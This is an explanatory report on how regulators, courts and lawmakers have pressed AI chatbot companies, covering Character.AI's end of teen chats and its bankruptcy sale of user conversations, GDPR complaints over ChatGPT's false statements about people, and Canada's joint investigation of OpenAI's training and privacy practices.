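Character.AI, which former Google researchers founded in 2021, lets people create characters and talk to ones made by others. Unlike Luka, it openly allowed teenagers to use it. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that parents and lawmakers accused its chatbots of drawing minors into sexual conversations and discussions of self-harm.

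The company first tried to change what its chatbots said to teenagers, introducing a separate model for them in December 2024 with stricter limits on romantic and sexual content. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. They could keep their accounts and use other features, such as making stories. The company called the measures "more conservative than our peers".

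Character.AI removed all open-ended conversations for teenagers, which is a level 1 change on the five-level scale, and used a level 2 age check to enforce it. Adults' conversations stayed the same. Replika, by contrast, had removed one kind of conversation for adults and later restored it for many of them.

Several kinds of pressure came before the announcement:

- **Private lawsuits.** In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, and other families followed. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case go ahead, which exposed the company to a trial and possible damages.
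- **State attorneys general.** Texas opened an investigation in December 2024. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned Character.AI and other AI companies that they would hold them responsible for harm to children.
- **The Federal Trade Commission (FTC).** On 11 September 2025 this US consumer protection agency ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested their companion chatbots and limited the harm to minors.
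- **Legislation.** California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, on 13 October 2025. On 28 October, the day before the announcement, two US senators introduced a bill to bar minors from AI companions.

None of these forced the company to end the chats. The FTC used a power that lets it demand information for a study but not order changes. SB 243 requires companies to take steps against sexually explicit material and to remind users they know are minors to take breaks, but it still allows minors to talk to companions. The Senate bill would have gone as far as Character.AI did, but it was only a proposal.

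The lawsuits probably mattered most. The first was filed less than two months before Character.AI introduced its model for teenagers, and every teenager who kept chatting could lead to another claim. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. The FTC's order and the new legislation fit the timing of the final decision better, since the company had already faced lawsuits for a year. Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, but did not name the regulators.

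The Garante may have been one of them. It opened an investigation into Character.AI on 7 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, almost a year before the company acted. But it did not decide the case until 3 July 2026, seven months after teenagers lost open-ended chat.

The Garante fined Character.AI €158,000, about a thirtieth of Luka's fine. It found faults in the company's privacy information, protection of minors and age checks. The company had also been late in assessing the risks of its data processing and in appointing an EU representative. The Garante noted the measures Character.AI had introduced during the investigation and added three requirements, which Help Consumatori's *Intelligenza artificiale, il Garante privacy sanziona Character.AI* (2026) lists. The company had to make its age checks work properly, prevent blocked minors from registering again, and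 make minors' profiles private by default.

All three are level 2 changes. The Garante did not require any change in what the characters say. The company had 120 days from receiving the decision to report what it had done. The deadline therefore fell no earlier than 31 October, by which time Character.AI was bankrupt.

### Whom an age check protects

In both Italian cases, the clearest results concern who can use the service. The Garante found that Luka had introduced an age gate only after the order of February 2023, which makes this one of the better-documented effects of a privacy regulator on a chatbot. The only evidence that the Garante changed what companion chatbots say is a flagging tool, whose effect the Garante could not determine, and Luka's own accounts of its restrictions and filters. Luka said, for example, that its software detected phrases about self-harm and prompted the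 model to change the subject or suggest sources of help, but the final decision reports no test of this.

Privacy law is better suited to requiring age checks than to controlling what a chatbot says. A regulator can show, without judging any replies, that a company collected children's data for a service it describes as adults-only. To object to the replies, it would have to explain why a sexual or manipulative answer is unlawful data processing and what the chatbot should have said instead.

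The age check is arguably still the right remedy. Sexual conversation with a chatbot is legal for adults, and an effective check would protect children without taking anything from adults. It would also protect children from harms that content rules miss, such as dependence on a companion that never says anything explicit. Character.AI had already given teenagers a more restricted model before it closed their chats, which supports this argument.

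Age limits work only if the age check is effective. Luka's age gate relied mainly on the date of birth a user typed in, as ChatGPT's first age gate in Italy had. Stronger checks require more personal data. Luka proposed to use payment card details for its paid version and to look for signs in users' conversations that they were underage. The second method could catch a child who had lied at registration, but it means analysing every adult's intimate messages as well. A regulator that demands reliable checks on privacy grounds may therefore end up requiring more surveillance of lawful users.

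Even a perfect age check would not protect vulnerable adults. The Garante cited the danger to emotionally fragile people as one reason for blocking Replika, but five of its six conditions concerned age, notices or data rights. Only the sixth, the flagging tool, could help an adult in distress, who would have to recognise a harmful reply and report it.

### The sale of Character.AI's conversations

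Companion chatbots also leave a record of what people tell them. Character.AI stored every exchange on its servers, including conversations that lasted for weeks or months, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. When the company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, these conversations became an asset it could sell.

Two days later a group of state attorneys general told the court that any buyer would have to deal with child safety, age checks and privacy. They did not yet object to a sale but reserved the right to do so (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In late November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the terms of the auction. The data for sale included chats from 2.1 million minors, and the only bidder the company had disclosed was a firm set up the day before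 Character.AI chose it (Constantin, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, 2026). Officials said that some of the children's conversations were sexually explicit (Bell, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*, 2026).

The auction was due on 1 December. Giella reported that Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, urged the court to change the auction's terms, objecting that the company was offering children's conversations without meaningful safeguards. Leaving minors' data out of a sale would not delete it, and adults' conversations could still go to a company those adults did not choose.

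If Character.AI were sold, the new owner could also reverse the ban on teenage chat, which is company policy, unless the terms of the sale, a settlement or a new law prevented this. Any special protection for minors' data would depend on how well the company knew its users' ages. If a 15-year-old had registered as an adult and the company had never noticed, it would treat the account as an adult's and could sell its conversations with the rest.

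## Correcting false statements about people

The GDPR's accuracy principle requires companies to take reasonable steps against errors in information about people, whether or not anyone complains, and Article 16 lets a person demand the correction of a particular error. Between 2023 and 2025, European regulators received three complaints that OpenAI had failed to meet these duties after ChatGPT made false statements about people. None appears to have led to a decision. The fullest account of how OpenAI handles correction requests comes from the Canadian investigation.

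### Three complaints

Łukasz Olejnik, an independent cybersecurity and privacy researcher, asked ChatGPT to write his biography. ChatGPT got the title and date of one of his articles wrong, and in another answer it credited him with several articles he had not written. On 27 March 2023, three days before the Garante's order against ChatGPT, he asked OpenAI to correct the biography and tell him what data it held about him.

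OpenAI responded inconsistently to Olejnik's correction request. It first treated the request as settled because it had stopped ChatGPT from answering questions that contained his name. On 18 April it wrote that it could not change the false statement, and offered to prevent ChatGPT from generating his name. Either measure would also have kept his real publications out of ChatGPT's answers. Olejnik's lawyer described this exchange to Poland's data protection regulator on 29 August in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (Gawronski, 2023). Mobile World Live later reported, from the regulator's statement, that OpenAI had ignored the request, but according to the complaint, OpenAI kept replying until June without ever making the correction.

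The other two complaints came from noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna. In April 2024 it filed one for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. IAPP (2024), citing Politico, identified him as noyb's founder. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it could block the date for prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything else about him too. datenschutz notizen reported that when he asked for a copy of his data, OpenAI sent only his account information. The Austrian regulator attempted a settlement, and in June 2024 OpenAI sent him another reply, which noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* describes as apparently still incomplete.

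Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this was true, but ChatGPT correctly stated his home town, Trondheim, and how many sons he had. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the complaint, this mixture of true and false details was the main danger. Holmen said he was most afraid that someone would believe the story, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*.

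By the time noyb complained to Norway's regulator on 20 March 2025, OpenAI had released a new model that could search the web. In its complaint, noyb (2025) accepted that this might make ChatGPT less likely to repeat the story, but pointed out that the original conversation still existed. Adding web search was a level 3 change that OpenAI made for users in general. Nothing in the complaint links it to Holmen, who had received only a standard reply.

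The three complaints asked regulators for different things:

| Complaint | Change requested in ChatGPT | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Olejnik, Poland, August 2023 | Correct the data about him | Full access to his data and a copy of OpenAI's risk assessment for ChatGPT |
| Public figure, Austria, April 2024 | Bring the processing into line with the GDPR | An investigation of OpenAI's accuracy measures, access to his data and a fine |
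| Holmen, Norway, March 2025 | Delete the false answer and fine-tune the model to be accurate about him | A temporary limit on the use of his data and a fine |

Only the Holmen complaint specifies a change to the model itself, at level 4. It goes further than the Garante's 2023 correction condition, which let OpenAI choose the method.

The Polish regulator seemed closest to a decision. Its president said in May 2025 that one would come within weeks (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*), but none has come to light since. Both noyb complaints have moved to Ireland's DPC. The 2024 complaint reached the DPC's complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending 19 months after filing it. The DPC had become the lead authority in the Holmen case by the end of June 2025, according to noyb's record of the case. It was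 still handling that complaint in October 2026, according to *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an article by Jansen and the lawyer Per Meyerdierks.

### Whether the law requires a correction

The two noyb complaints, taken together, make an argument in four steps:

1. A false statement about a named person is personal data.
2. The accuracy principle therefore applies to it.
3. A warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not satisfy the principle.
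4. The difficulty of correcting a language model is no excuse.

Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, concluded that a system should not generate data about people if it cannot be accurate and transparent about them.

**False statements as personal data.** The GDPR's definition of personal data covers false information as well as true. Jansen and Meyerdierks question whether it covers every hallucination, which is a false statement that a model generates rather than copies from its training data. They think this depends on whether the output appears to be fact or fiction.

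If someone asked ChatGPT for a comic story in which a neighbour robs a bank, it would write false sentences about a real person, but few readers would take them as factual claims. This distinction could protect satire and fiction, but it does not help OpenAI much in these three cases, because the complainants asked for facts and ChatGPT presented its answers as facts.

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR measures accuracy against a company's purpose in processing the data, so the company can argue that its purpose does not require much accuracy. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts that it uses personal information to build models that produce relevant text by predicting the next word. A fluent but false biography could count as a success if judged only by that purpose.

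The Canadian regulators applied a similar legal test but looked at what people use the answers for. A wedding speech needs less accuracy than an assessment of someone's job application. OpenAI banned users from automating such high-stakes decisions without human review, but still let them use ChatGPT to support those decisions. It also let users ask for biographies, which can damage someone's reputation even when users follow the rules. The regulators required OpenAI to give users enough information to judge whether an answer was accurate enough for their purpose, but did not require every statement to be correct.

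The EU regulators' task force on ChatGPT took a related view in the European Data Protection Board's *Report of the Work Undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). It accepted that training is not necessarily meant to provide accurate facts, but held that the accuracy principle still applies because users are likely to treat the answers as accurate, including answers about people. These views were preliminary, and each regulator remained free to reach its own conclusions.

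The reference to purpose therefore weakens noyb's conclusion more than its premise, because the principle can apply to ChatGPT's answers without requiring perfect accuracy. Neither the task force nor the Canadian regulators set an acceptable error rate. De Graaf's position would in practice require ChatGPT to stop discussing people, since no developer can guarantee that a language model will never make a mistake.

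**Disclaimers.** OpenAI told Olejnik that it already warned users about false answers in ChatGPT's interface and terms of use. In the Holmen complaint, noyb treated such warnings as an admission that OpenAI could not comply with the law. The task force considered the warnings useful for transparency but not enough to meet the accuracy requirement.

The Canadian regulators gave warnings more weight, because a user who knows how unreliable an answer is can decide whether to rely on it. They criticised OpenAI for making its warnings hard to notice and for failing to measure how accurate ChatGPT was about people. By this reasoning, a better warning can help a company meet its accuracy duty.

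That helps someone deciding whether to trust an answer more than it helps the person the answer is about. Holmen could not control whether someone who read the murder story would check it. Even a careful user may struggle to separate the true parts from the false, and the Canadian investigators noted that ChatGPT's authoritative tone makes this harder.

OpenAI could argue that the GDPR does not require the impossible, because Article 5(1)(d) requires only "every reasonable step". The task force rejected technical impossibility as a justification for breaking the GDPR. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the accuracy principle allows a company to erase false data instead of correcting it. If OpenAI cannot teach ChatGPT someone's real date of birth, it may still be able to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong one.

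In 2024 OpenAI refused to block the false birth date, saying it would have had to remove everything about a public figure, including information that the public has an interest in knowing. By 2026 it had told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it could block a single detail. The public record does not show whether the noyb complaint influenced this change. Because a limit that OpenAI presented as technical in 2024 was gone within about two years, regulators should be wary of treating such limits as permanent.

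### How often ChatGPT is wrong about people

Which steps are reasonable depends partly on how often ChatGPT gets facts about people wrong. OpenAI had not measured this for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, an OpenAI co-founder had told the press that factual accuracy was the company's biggest concern before it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI went ahead because limited tests suggested that ChatGPT was somewhat more factual than other models.

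The Canadian investigators found nine internal tests of GPT-4 in subjects such as history, science and computer code. GPT-4 scored about 70% to 80% on them, and GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average. The regulators concluded that 20% to 50% of answers were wrong, depending on the model and the subject. OpenAI objected that the tests did not measure overall accuracy or the accuracy of answers about people.

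The regulators then asked for accuracy figures on statements about people. OpenAI cited an outside study that had found a hallucination rate of 3%, but the study had tested how well models summarised a document they were given. When the regulators asked again, OpenAI confirmed that it had not assessed the accuracy of either model's statements about people.

The federal commissioner and Alberta's regulator found that OpenAI had broken their accuracy rules. British Columbia's regulator limited its finding to cases where someone used an answer to make a decision about a person or where the information went to another organisation.

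OpenAI later tested newer models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly accessible facts. It also tested GPT-5-Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers, on open-ended questions about people, places and concepts. The investigation report gives these results:

| Test | Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | Several models | 15.5% to 70%, average 41% | Not tested |
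| LongFacts Concepts, hallucination rate | GPT-5-Thinking | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFacts Objects, hallucination rate | GPT-5-Thinking | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, hallucination rate | GPT-5-Thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |

The PersonQA results exclude GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, so they cannot show how much GPT-5 improved on the earlier models. GPT-4.5 scored highest, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, scored lowest. An accuracy of 41% does not necessarily mean that 59% of the answers were false, because a model can also decline to answer.

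OpenAI made a better comparison by asking GPT-5-Thinking and an earlier reasoning model, o3, the same questions. It reported that GPT-5-Thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without web search. To the regulators, the published results appeared to support the company's statement that hallucinations had become less frequent.

FActScore is the most relevant of the three GPT-5 tests because it asks for people's biographies. The original test splits each biography into single factual claims and checks them separately. If OpenAI counted errors the same way, a biography with 30 claims would have about one error on average without web search. With search, there would be roughly one error in every three such biographies.

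Web search cut the FActScore error rate by nearly three quarters without changing the model's weights. But in the Canadian tests, GPT-4 with web search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 without it in response to the same questions. The regulators also held that web search did not fully solve the accuracy problem, because ChatGPT does not search before every answer.

These results are the newest in the Canadian report, but they do not cover the models OpenAI has released since. They are also weak evidence about people like Holmen, because FActScore covers notable people, whom many web pages describe. A model has much less information about a private person, and neither OpenAI nor the regulators reported an error rate for private people.

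### What OpenAI does with a correction request

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes OpenAI's procedure from the company's own account:

1. The person writes through OpenAI's privacy portal or by email, identifies the false statement and supplies links to the conversation and any web pages it cites.
2. OpenAI checks that the information relates to the person making the request. An email address or phone number can establish the link, and OpenAI accepts other identifiers if they are specific enough to verify.
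3. It checks whether the model gives the disputed information in its answers.
4. It assesses whether the information is false, whether the person is a public figure and whether other people share the name.
5. If the information is false, OpenAI may try to correct it by fine-tuning the model.
6. If correction is not possible, OpenAI puts the person's verified details, such as their name, on its blocklist.

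OpenAI told the regulators about two newer measures, both at level 3. It can prompt the model to search the web before answering questions about someone who has asked for a correction. It can also block one detail about a public figure, such as a false birth date, and still let ChatGPT discuss the rest, including the person's career.

OpenAI needs these workarounds because a language model, unlike a database, has no records of individual people for an employee to correct. The training data may also contain no false source to remove. ChatGPT could have produced the Holmen story by combining his name with patterns from news reports about murders, without any document having accused him.

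Fine-tuning can make a correct answer more likely but cannot guarantee one. After training, the model might answer "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" correctly but still repeat the false story when someone words the question differently or asks in another language.

Web search avoids this problem if reliable pages about the person exist. It would probably have helped Olejnik, whose publications are online. It helps less with private people who are barely mentioned online, and a model that uses it can repeat false accusations published by others.

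The federal commissioner accepted that OpenAI's measures together gave people an adequate way to correct answers about themselves. The evidence for this is thin, because the investigation report gives no success rate for fine-tuning or the search prompt, and OpenAI did not say how often it could confirm that the information was about the person who complained.

Several groups remain without a full remedy:

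- **People OpenAI cannot match to the statement.** It will neither correct nor block the information for them. This was the main gap the regulators found.
- **People who never see the false answer.** ChatGPT may give it only to an employer, a landlord or a neighbour.
- **People who need ChatGPT to discuss them accurately.** If correction fails, the blocklist hides the truth along with the error, which could cost a doctor or a researcher professionally.
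- **People who share a blocked name.** ChatGPT may stop answering questions about them too, although they asked for nothing.

### A false claim about someone with a common name

In a hypothetical case, a landlord in Milan asks ChatGPT about a prospective tenant, a nurse called Maria Rossi, and gets the answer that she has a conviction for stealing medicine. The landlord shows her the answer. She has never been in trouble with the police, and she sends OpenAI a link to the conversation.

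OpenAI first has to establish that the statement is about Maria Rossi, the nurse who sent the request. Her email address can confirm that she sent it, but not that the statement refers to her rather than to another nurse with the same name. If OpenAI cannot tell, it leaves the statement unchanged.

In a related finding about access to training data, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reasoned that information may not be someone's personal information if OpenAI cannot uniquely link it to them, and therefore accepted that the privacy risk was limited. That reasoning applies less well to a chatbot's answer, because the person who asked may know whom they meant. A landlord who asks about Maria Rossi with her application on the desk, for example, knows which Maria Rossi the answer concerns.

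Suppose the conversation names the clinic where she works, and OpenAI accepts that the claim is about her. OpenAI then has to test whether ChatGPT makes the claim. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the accusation may not come up again in the test. The landlord's conversation would show that ChatGPT made the accusation once, but that would give OpenAI little basis for measuring whether a correction had worked.

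If the claim does come up again, every available measure has a drawback:

| Measure | Likely result for Maria Rossi |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Might correct the answer, but the claim could return when someone words the question differently |
| Blocking her name | Stops the claim, but also blocks answers about every other Maria Rossi |
| Prompting a web search | Might find nothing about her, or confuse her with someone of the same name |
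| Blocking one detail | Would fit the problem, but OpenAI described this measure only for public figures |

OpenAI considers whether other people share the name when it assesses a request, so it might decide not to block hers. The tool that masks private people's names before training might not stop this from happening again either. It keeps a future model from learning some facts about her, but the landlord supplies her name in the question, and the model can still invent claims about her.

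She would get more protection from a model that refused to discuss the criminal records of private individuals. She wouldn't have to file a complaint or prove her identity, and the refusals would also protect the many people who never learn what ChatGPT has written about them. OpenAI already trains its models to withhold private or sensitive information. It told the Canadian regulators that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had done so in 98% and 100% of cases in an internal test, but offered no corroboration. The regulators still found false statements about private individuals in the two models' answers.

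## Changes negotiated during an investigation

The Canadian investigation that looked at OpenAI's handling of correction requests also covered how the company trains ChatGPT, what choices it gives users and how long it keeps data. ChatGPT stayed online in Canada throughout. Unlike the Garante, which had relied on a suspension, the Canadian regulators relied on questions, draft findings and discussion.

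### From one complaint to a joint report

According to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*, the federal commissioner announced an investigation on 4 April 2023. This was five days after the Garante's order against ChatGPT. The investigation began with one person's complaint that OpenAI had used their information without consent. In May the commissioner closed that complaint and opened a wider investigation with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, to pool expertise and avoid duplicating work.

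Investigators collected written submissions from OpenAI's lawyers and interviewed several employees in San Francisco, in Gatineau and by video. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the federal commissioner's laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. They created accounts, exported data, recorded the warnings ChatGPT displayed and tried to work out whom OpenAI treats as a public figure.

The regulators then sent OpenAI a preliminary report with draft findings and recommendations, and met the company several times to discuss it. Their final report does not date the preliminary one, which they wrote after they had finished gathering evidence and so no earlier than the last tests in May 2024.

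The discussions changed the regulators' position as well as OpenAI's. Quebec's regulator had provisionally found that OpenAI did not properly tell ChatGPT account holders about using their chats for training. The regulator dropped this finding after OpenAI pointed to an extra pop-up window. OpenAI still maintained that it had complied with the law in most respects, but it agreed to further measures. The regulators published the final report on 6 May 2026, 1,128 days after the federal announcement.

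### What OpenAI changed during the investigation

The table lists the main changes other than those to accuracy and correction.

| Change | Date | Before or after the preliminary report? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch that keeps new chats out of training but turns off chat history | April 2023 | Before | 2 |
| Opt-out without losing chat history | April 2024 | Before | 2 |
| Retirement of GPT-3.5 | July 2024 | Unknown | 4, through newly trained replacements |
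| Retirement of GPT-4 | April 2025 | Unknown | 4, through newly trained replacements |
| Training filter | In existence by August 2025 | Unknown; OpenAI told the regulators about it afterwards | 4 |
| Missing opt-out restored in mobile browsers | 4 November 2025 | Unknown | 2 |
| Formal retention policy | Not published | Unknown; OpenAI told the regulators about it afterwards | 5, where it leads to deletion |

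Before training, OpenAI runs a filter that masks personal details in web pages, licensed data and users' conversations. If someone wrote on a forum, "My neighbour Daniel Roy, of 14 Elm Street, has diabetes," the filter should mask the name and address, so that the model is trained only on a sentence about a neighbour with diabetes. For public figures, it is supposed to mask a home address but keep a business address.

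OpenAI gave the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada two sets of results for the filter. On a public benchmark of about 300,000 text samples, the filter found 98% to 99% of the personal information and wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of the other text. OpenAI had first fine-tuned it on a small part of the same benchmark, which probably improved these results. On 80,000 chat excerpts labelled by people, the filter found 25% more identifiers than the outside tool OpenAI had used before, and raised over 96% fewer false alarms.

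Both tests used synthetic text. Real forum posts contain nicknames, misspellings and private jokes, so the filter may miss more in practice. Even at the reported rate, it would miss 10 to 20 million of every billion identifiers. Masking also does little to protect people who can be identified from the remaining details, such as the only doctor in a named village. The federal commissioner accepted that some information about private individuals would still get through, but thought it might be a small share.

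OpenAI has also released a small model called Privacy Filter that other developers can download. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text*, that version does not guarantee legally compliant anonymization and works less well on text in languages other than English. If the internal tool has the same weakness, it protects French speakers in Quebec less well. The Canadian report gives no separate figure for French.

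The regulators also used the filter as evidence against OpenAI. They reasoned that if the company could build it now, it could have found a less intrusive way to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a similar cost. This does not quite follow. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) explains that the company trained the filter using its own models, and the ones it had in 2022 were much weaker. The argument could also discourage companies from telling a regulator about improvements, because each one might count as proof of an earlier failure.

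At first, users who opted out of training through ChatGPT's settings, rather than the older online form, also lost their chat history. The regulators called this a "deceptive design pattern" because OpenAI had no need to link the two. OpenAI told the regulators that only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out by October 2023. Many users probably did not know about the option or did not want to lose their history, so the regulators did not take the low number as evidence that users were content.

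In April 2024 OpenAI separated the two settings and added temporary chats, which it does not use for training. It also began letting people use ChatGPT without an account. These users were supposed to get their own opt-out between April and June, but for a time it did not appear in mobile browsers. OpenAI fixed this on 4 November 2025. OpenAI left training on by default throughout, so users still had to find the switch and turn it off.

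**Retention.** While the regulators were gathering evidence, OpenAI limited how long it kept some user data but set no limit for the raw text it had collected from the web. It wanted to keep this text to repeat experiments, audit its models and improve its filters. OpenAI later reported adopting a formal policy for datasets it no longer needs for training or repeating research. It moves them to a restricted archive and keeps them as historical benchmarks. The policy does not necessarily require OpenAI to delete old web data, even if the original pages have disappeared.

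OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). OpenAI also confirmed that it had not built its current models on either one, which matters because a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 would have started with weights trained on unfiltered text. The federal commissioner concluded that the retirements had in effect ended the excessive use of personal information to train ChatGPT.

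### Promises with deadlines

OpenAI agreed to do more after the final report came out:

- **On publication, 6 May 2026:** publish a blog post for Canadians about its privacy practices, in English and French, and promote it in the media.
- **Within three months, by 6 August:** explain its sources of training data more fully, and warn people without an account, before their first prompt, that it may use their chats for training.
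- **Within six months, by 6 November:** make data exports easier to read and explain how to challenge them, report on the controls over archived datasets, and test a new refusal that protects under-age relatives of public figures.
- **Every quarter until it has met all of these:** report to the regulators.

The refusal is the only measure that could change ChatGPT's answers, and it would do so at level 3. For example, it would stop the model from giving the name or date of birth of a politician's young daughter, even if a news site had published them. OpenAI promised to test this measure but did not commit to adopting it.

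There is public evidence that OpenAI kept two of the promises. A spokesperson told paNOW, a Saskatchewan news site, that OpenAI had published the blog post. The company has also expanded its article on training data, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, which referred only to publicly available information in general when the regulators examined it. OpenAI now mentions public forums, blogs and posts in the article, and warns people who take part in online discussions that it may train on what they write. This matches the August commitment, although the date of the edit is unclear.

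The regulators had wanted OpenAI to stop collecting data from forums. What they got was a clearer statement that it does so.

It is unclear whether OpenAI met the other deadlines. Anyone can check the new warning by opening ChatGPT without logging in, and users can look at their own exports. The controls over archived data and the test of the refusal are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI did not promise to publish its quarterly reports.

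### Why the regulators reached different outcomes

All four regulators found that OpenAI had broken their rules on consent or notice and had collected too much personal information from the web to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They disagreed on whether OpenAI's new measures solved the consent problem.

Canada's federal privacy commissioner found the case against OpenAI "conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI broke the law but has fixed the problem, provided that it keeps its promises. PIPEDA allows a company to rely on implied consent if the information is not sensitive and people would reasonably expect the use. The commissioner found that OpenAI met neither condition when it trained the two models. However, the commissioner thought that by 2026 the filter and the trained refusals had reduced the risk, and people knew more about how companies train AI, so OpenAI could rely on implied consent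 for future models.

The matter is unresolved in British Columbia and Alberta, whose laws set out more exactly when a company can use personal information without express consent. In general, people must have voluntarily given the information to that company for that purpose, or the company must have notified them and given them a chance to refuse. Even if OpenAI now masks their name, someone who described an illness on a forum in 2012 gave that information to the forum, not to OpenAI, and never received a notice from OpenAI.

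Quebec's regulator considered the complaint conditionally resolved on the purpose of the data collection, people's rights over their data and OpenAI's accountability, but left consent and retention unresolved. It wanted OpenAI to check whether websites had told people that others could use their posts to train AI.

Since 22 September 2023, Quebec has also required companies to make the most protective privacy settings the default. The regulator therefore recommended that OpenAI keep chats out of training unless users choose to include them. OpenAI argued that the rule covers disclosure to other people, not a company's own use of data. The regulator rejected this argument, partly because a model trained on chats might reveal something from them to another user. OpenAI's commitments do not include changing the default.

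Quebec was stricter than the other three regulators on some other points, but more lenient about training on account holders' chats. It decided that OpenAI had told account holders enough about this use, while the others held that the company should have asked for express consent.

In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* (2026), the legal scholar Teresa Scassa argues that the federal commissioner stretched implied consent to make up for PIPEDA's lack of a legitimate interests ground like the GDPR's. This reasoning is weakest when someone else has posted the information, because people can hardly imply consent to the use of a post they have never seen. But Scassa also sees value in a negotiated solution that probably avoided litigation, and she blames the outdated law more than the commissioner.

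### What "unresolved" requires of OpenAI

An unresolved finding does not by itself require OpenAI to do anything new. The provincial laws still apply, and the regulators' finding that OpenAI broke them stands. But without an order, OpenAI can keep offering ChatGPT in British Columbia and Alberta, and has no deadline for deleting a model or obtaining consent.

The provincial regulators could still issue orders. Quebec's regulator has said it will consider how OpenAI responds to its recommendations before deciding whether to investigate further or order changes. In the other two provinces, it is unclear what an order on consent would require. If OpenAI cannot obtain consent for scraped data, full compliance might mean training without the personal information of people in those provinces.

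The Canadian privacy authorities also declined to decide whether OpenAI's newer models break the law. Their finding mainly concerns two models that OpenAI no longer offers, so an order against its current models would probably need new evidence. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) calls on legislators to modernise the law.

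### Did the investigation cause the changes?

The regulators gave their investigation much of the credit. The title of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2026) says the investigation "leads to better protections". Alberta's regulator wrote that OpenAI had begun to act during the investigation and in response to the regulators' findings and recommendations. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), the federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said that OpenAI took steps "following our investigation". However, OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 almost two years before the investigation ended.

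The final report is less consistent. In one place, the regulators refer to measures that OpenAI implemented in response to the preliminary report, but elsewhere they write that OpenAI responded by telling them about measures it had already introduced. These claims differ because a company can tell a regulator about a tool that it built for other reasons.

Five questions help to judge whether a regulator caused a change, in this case or any other:

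1. **Timing:** Did the change follow a specific demand, or only the start of an investigation?
2. **Match:** Did the company do what the regulator asked, especially if the request was unusual?
3. **Commercial motive:** Did the company have a business reason to make the change anyway?
4. **Other pressure:** Had a regulator elsewhere asked for the same thing?
5. **Source:** Does the evidence come from anyone other than the company and the regulator, who may both want the change to look like a success?

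The case for a regulator's influence is particularly strong if the company first refused and then gave way. Applied to OpenAI's changes, the questions give different answers:

| Change | Evidence that the investigation mattered | Other explanations | Likely role of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New notices, fuller article and clearer exports | OpenAI agreed to them after specific criticism | Few | Main cause |
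| Formal retention policy | The regulators recommended one | OpenAI was already writing it | Possibly sped it up |
| Training filter | It partly meets a recommendation to remove more personal data | Commercial value and European law | Possible but unproven |
| Opt-out without losing history | OpenAI made the change while investigators were testing ChatGPT | A wider redesign and European pressure | Possible but unproven |
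| Retirement of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | None of the recommendations asked for it | Routine replacement of older models | Probably little or none |

The article on training data is the clearest success. OpenAI first argued that its wording matched industry practice and that more detail would be a burden with little benefit to the public, but it agreed to add the detail after further discussions. The regulators also objected that the new warning for people without an account appeared only after the first prompt, and on 24 March 2026 OpenAI told Quebec's regulator that it would move the warning.

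The filter matters more for what models learn, but the evidence about why OpenAI built it is weaker. If the regulators sent their preliminary report after August 2025, its recommendations cannot have prompted the filter, though their earlier questions might have. The regulators could partly settle this by publishing the report's date and asking OpenAI when it started work on the filter.

OpenAI had other reasons to build the filter. It promoted the filter as better than standard tools on the market, and it wanted to replace the weaker outside tool it was using on conversations. It also had to satisfy European law. In its article on training data, OpenAI relies on legitimate interests under laws like the GDPR, which is easier to defend if its models learn less about private individuals.

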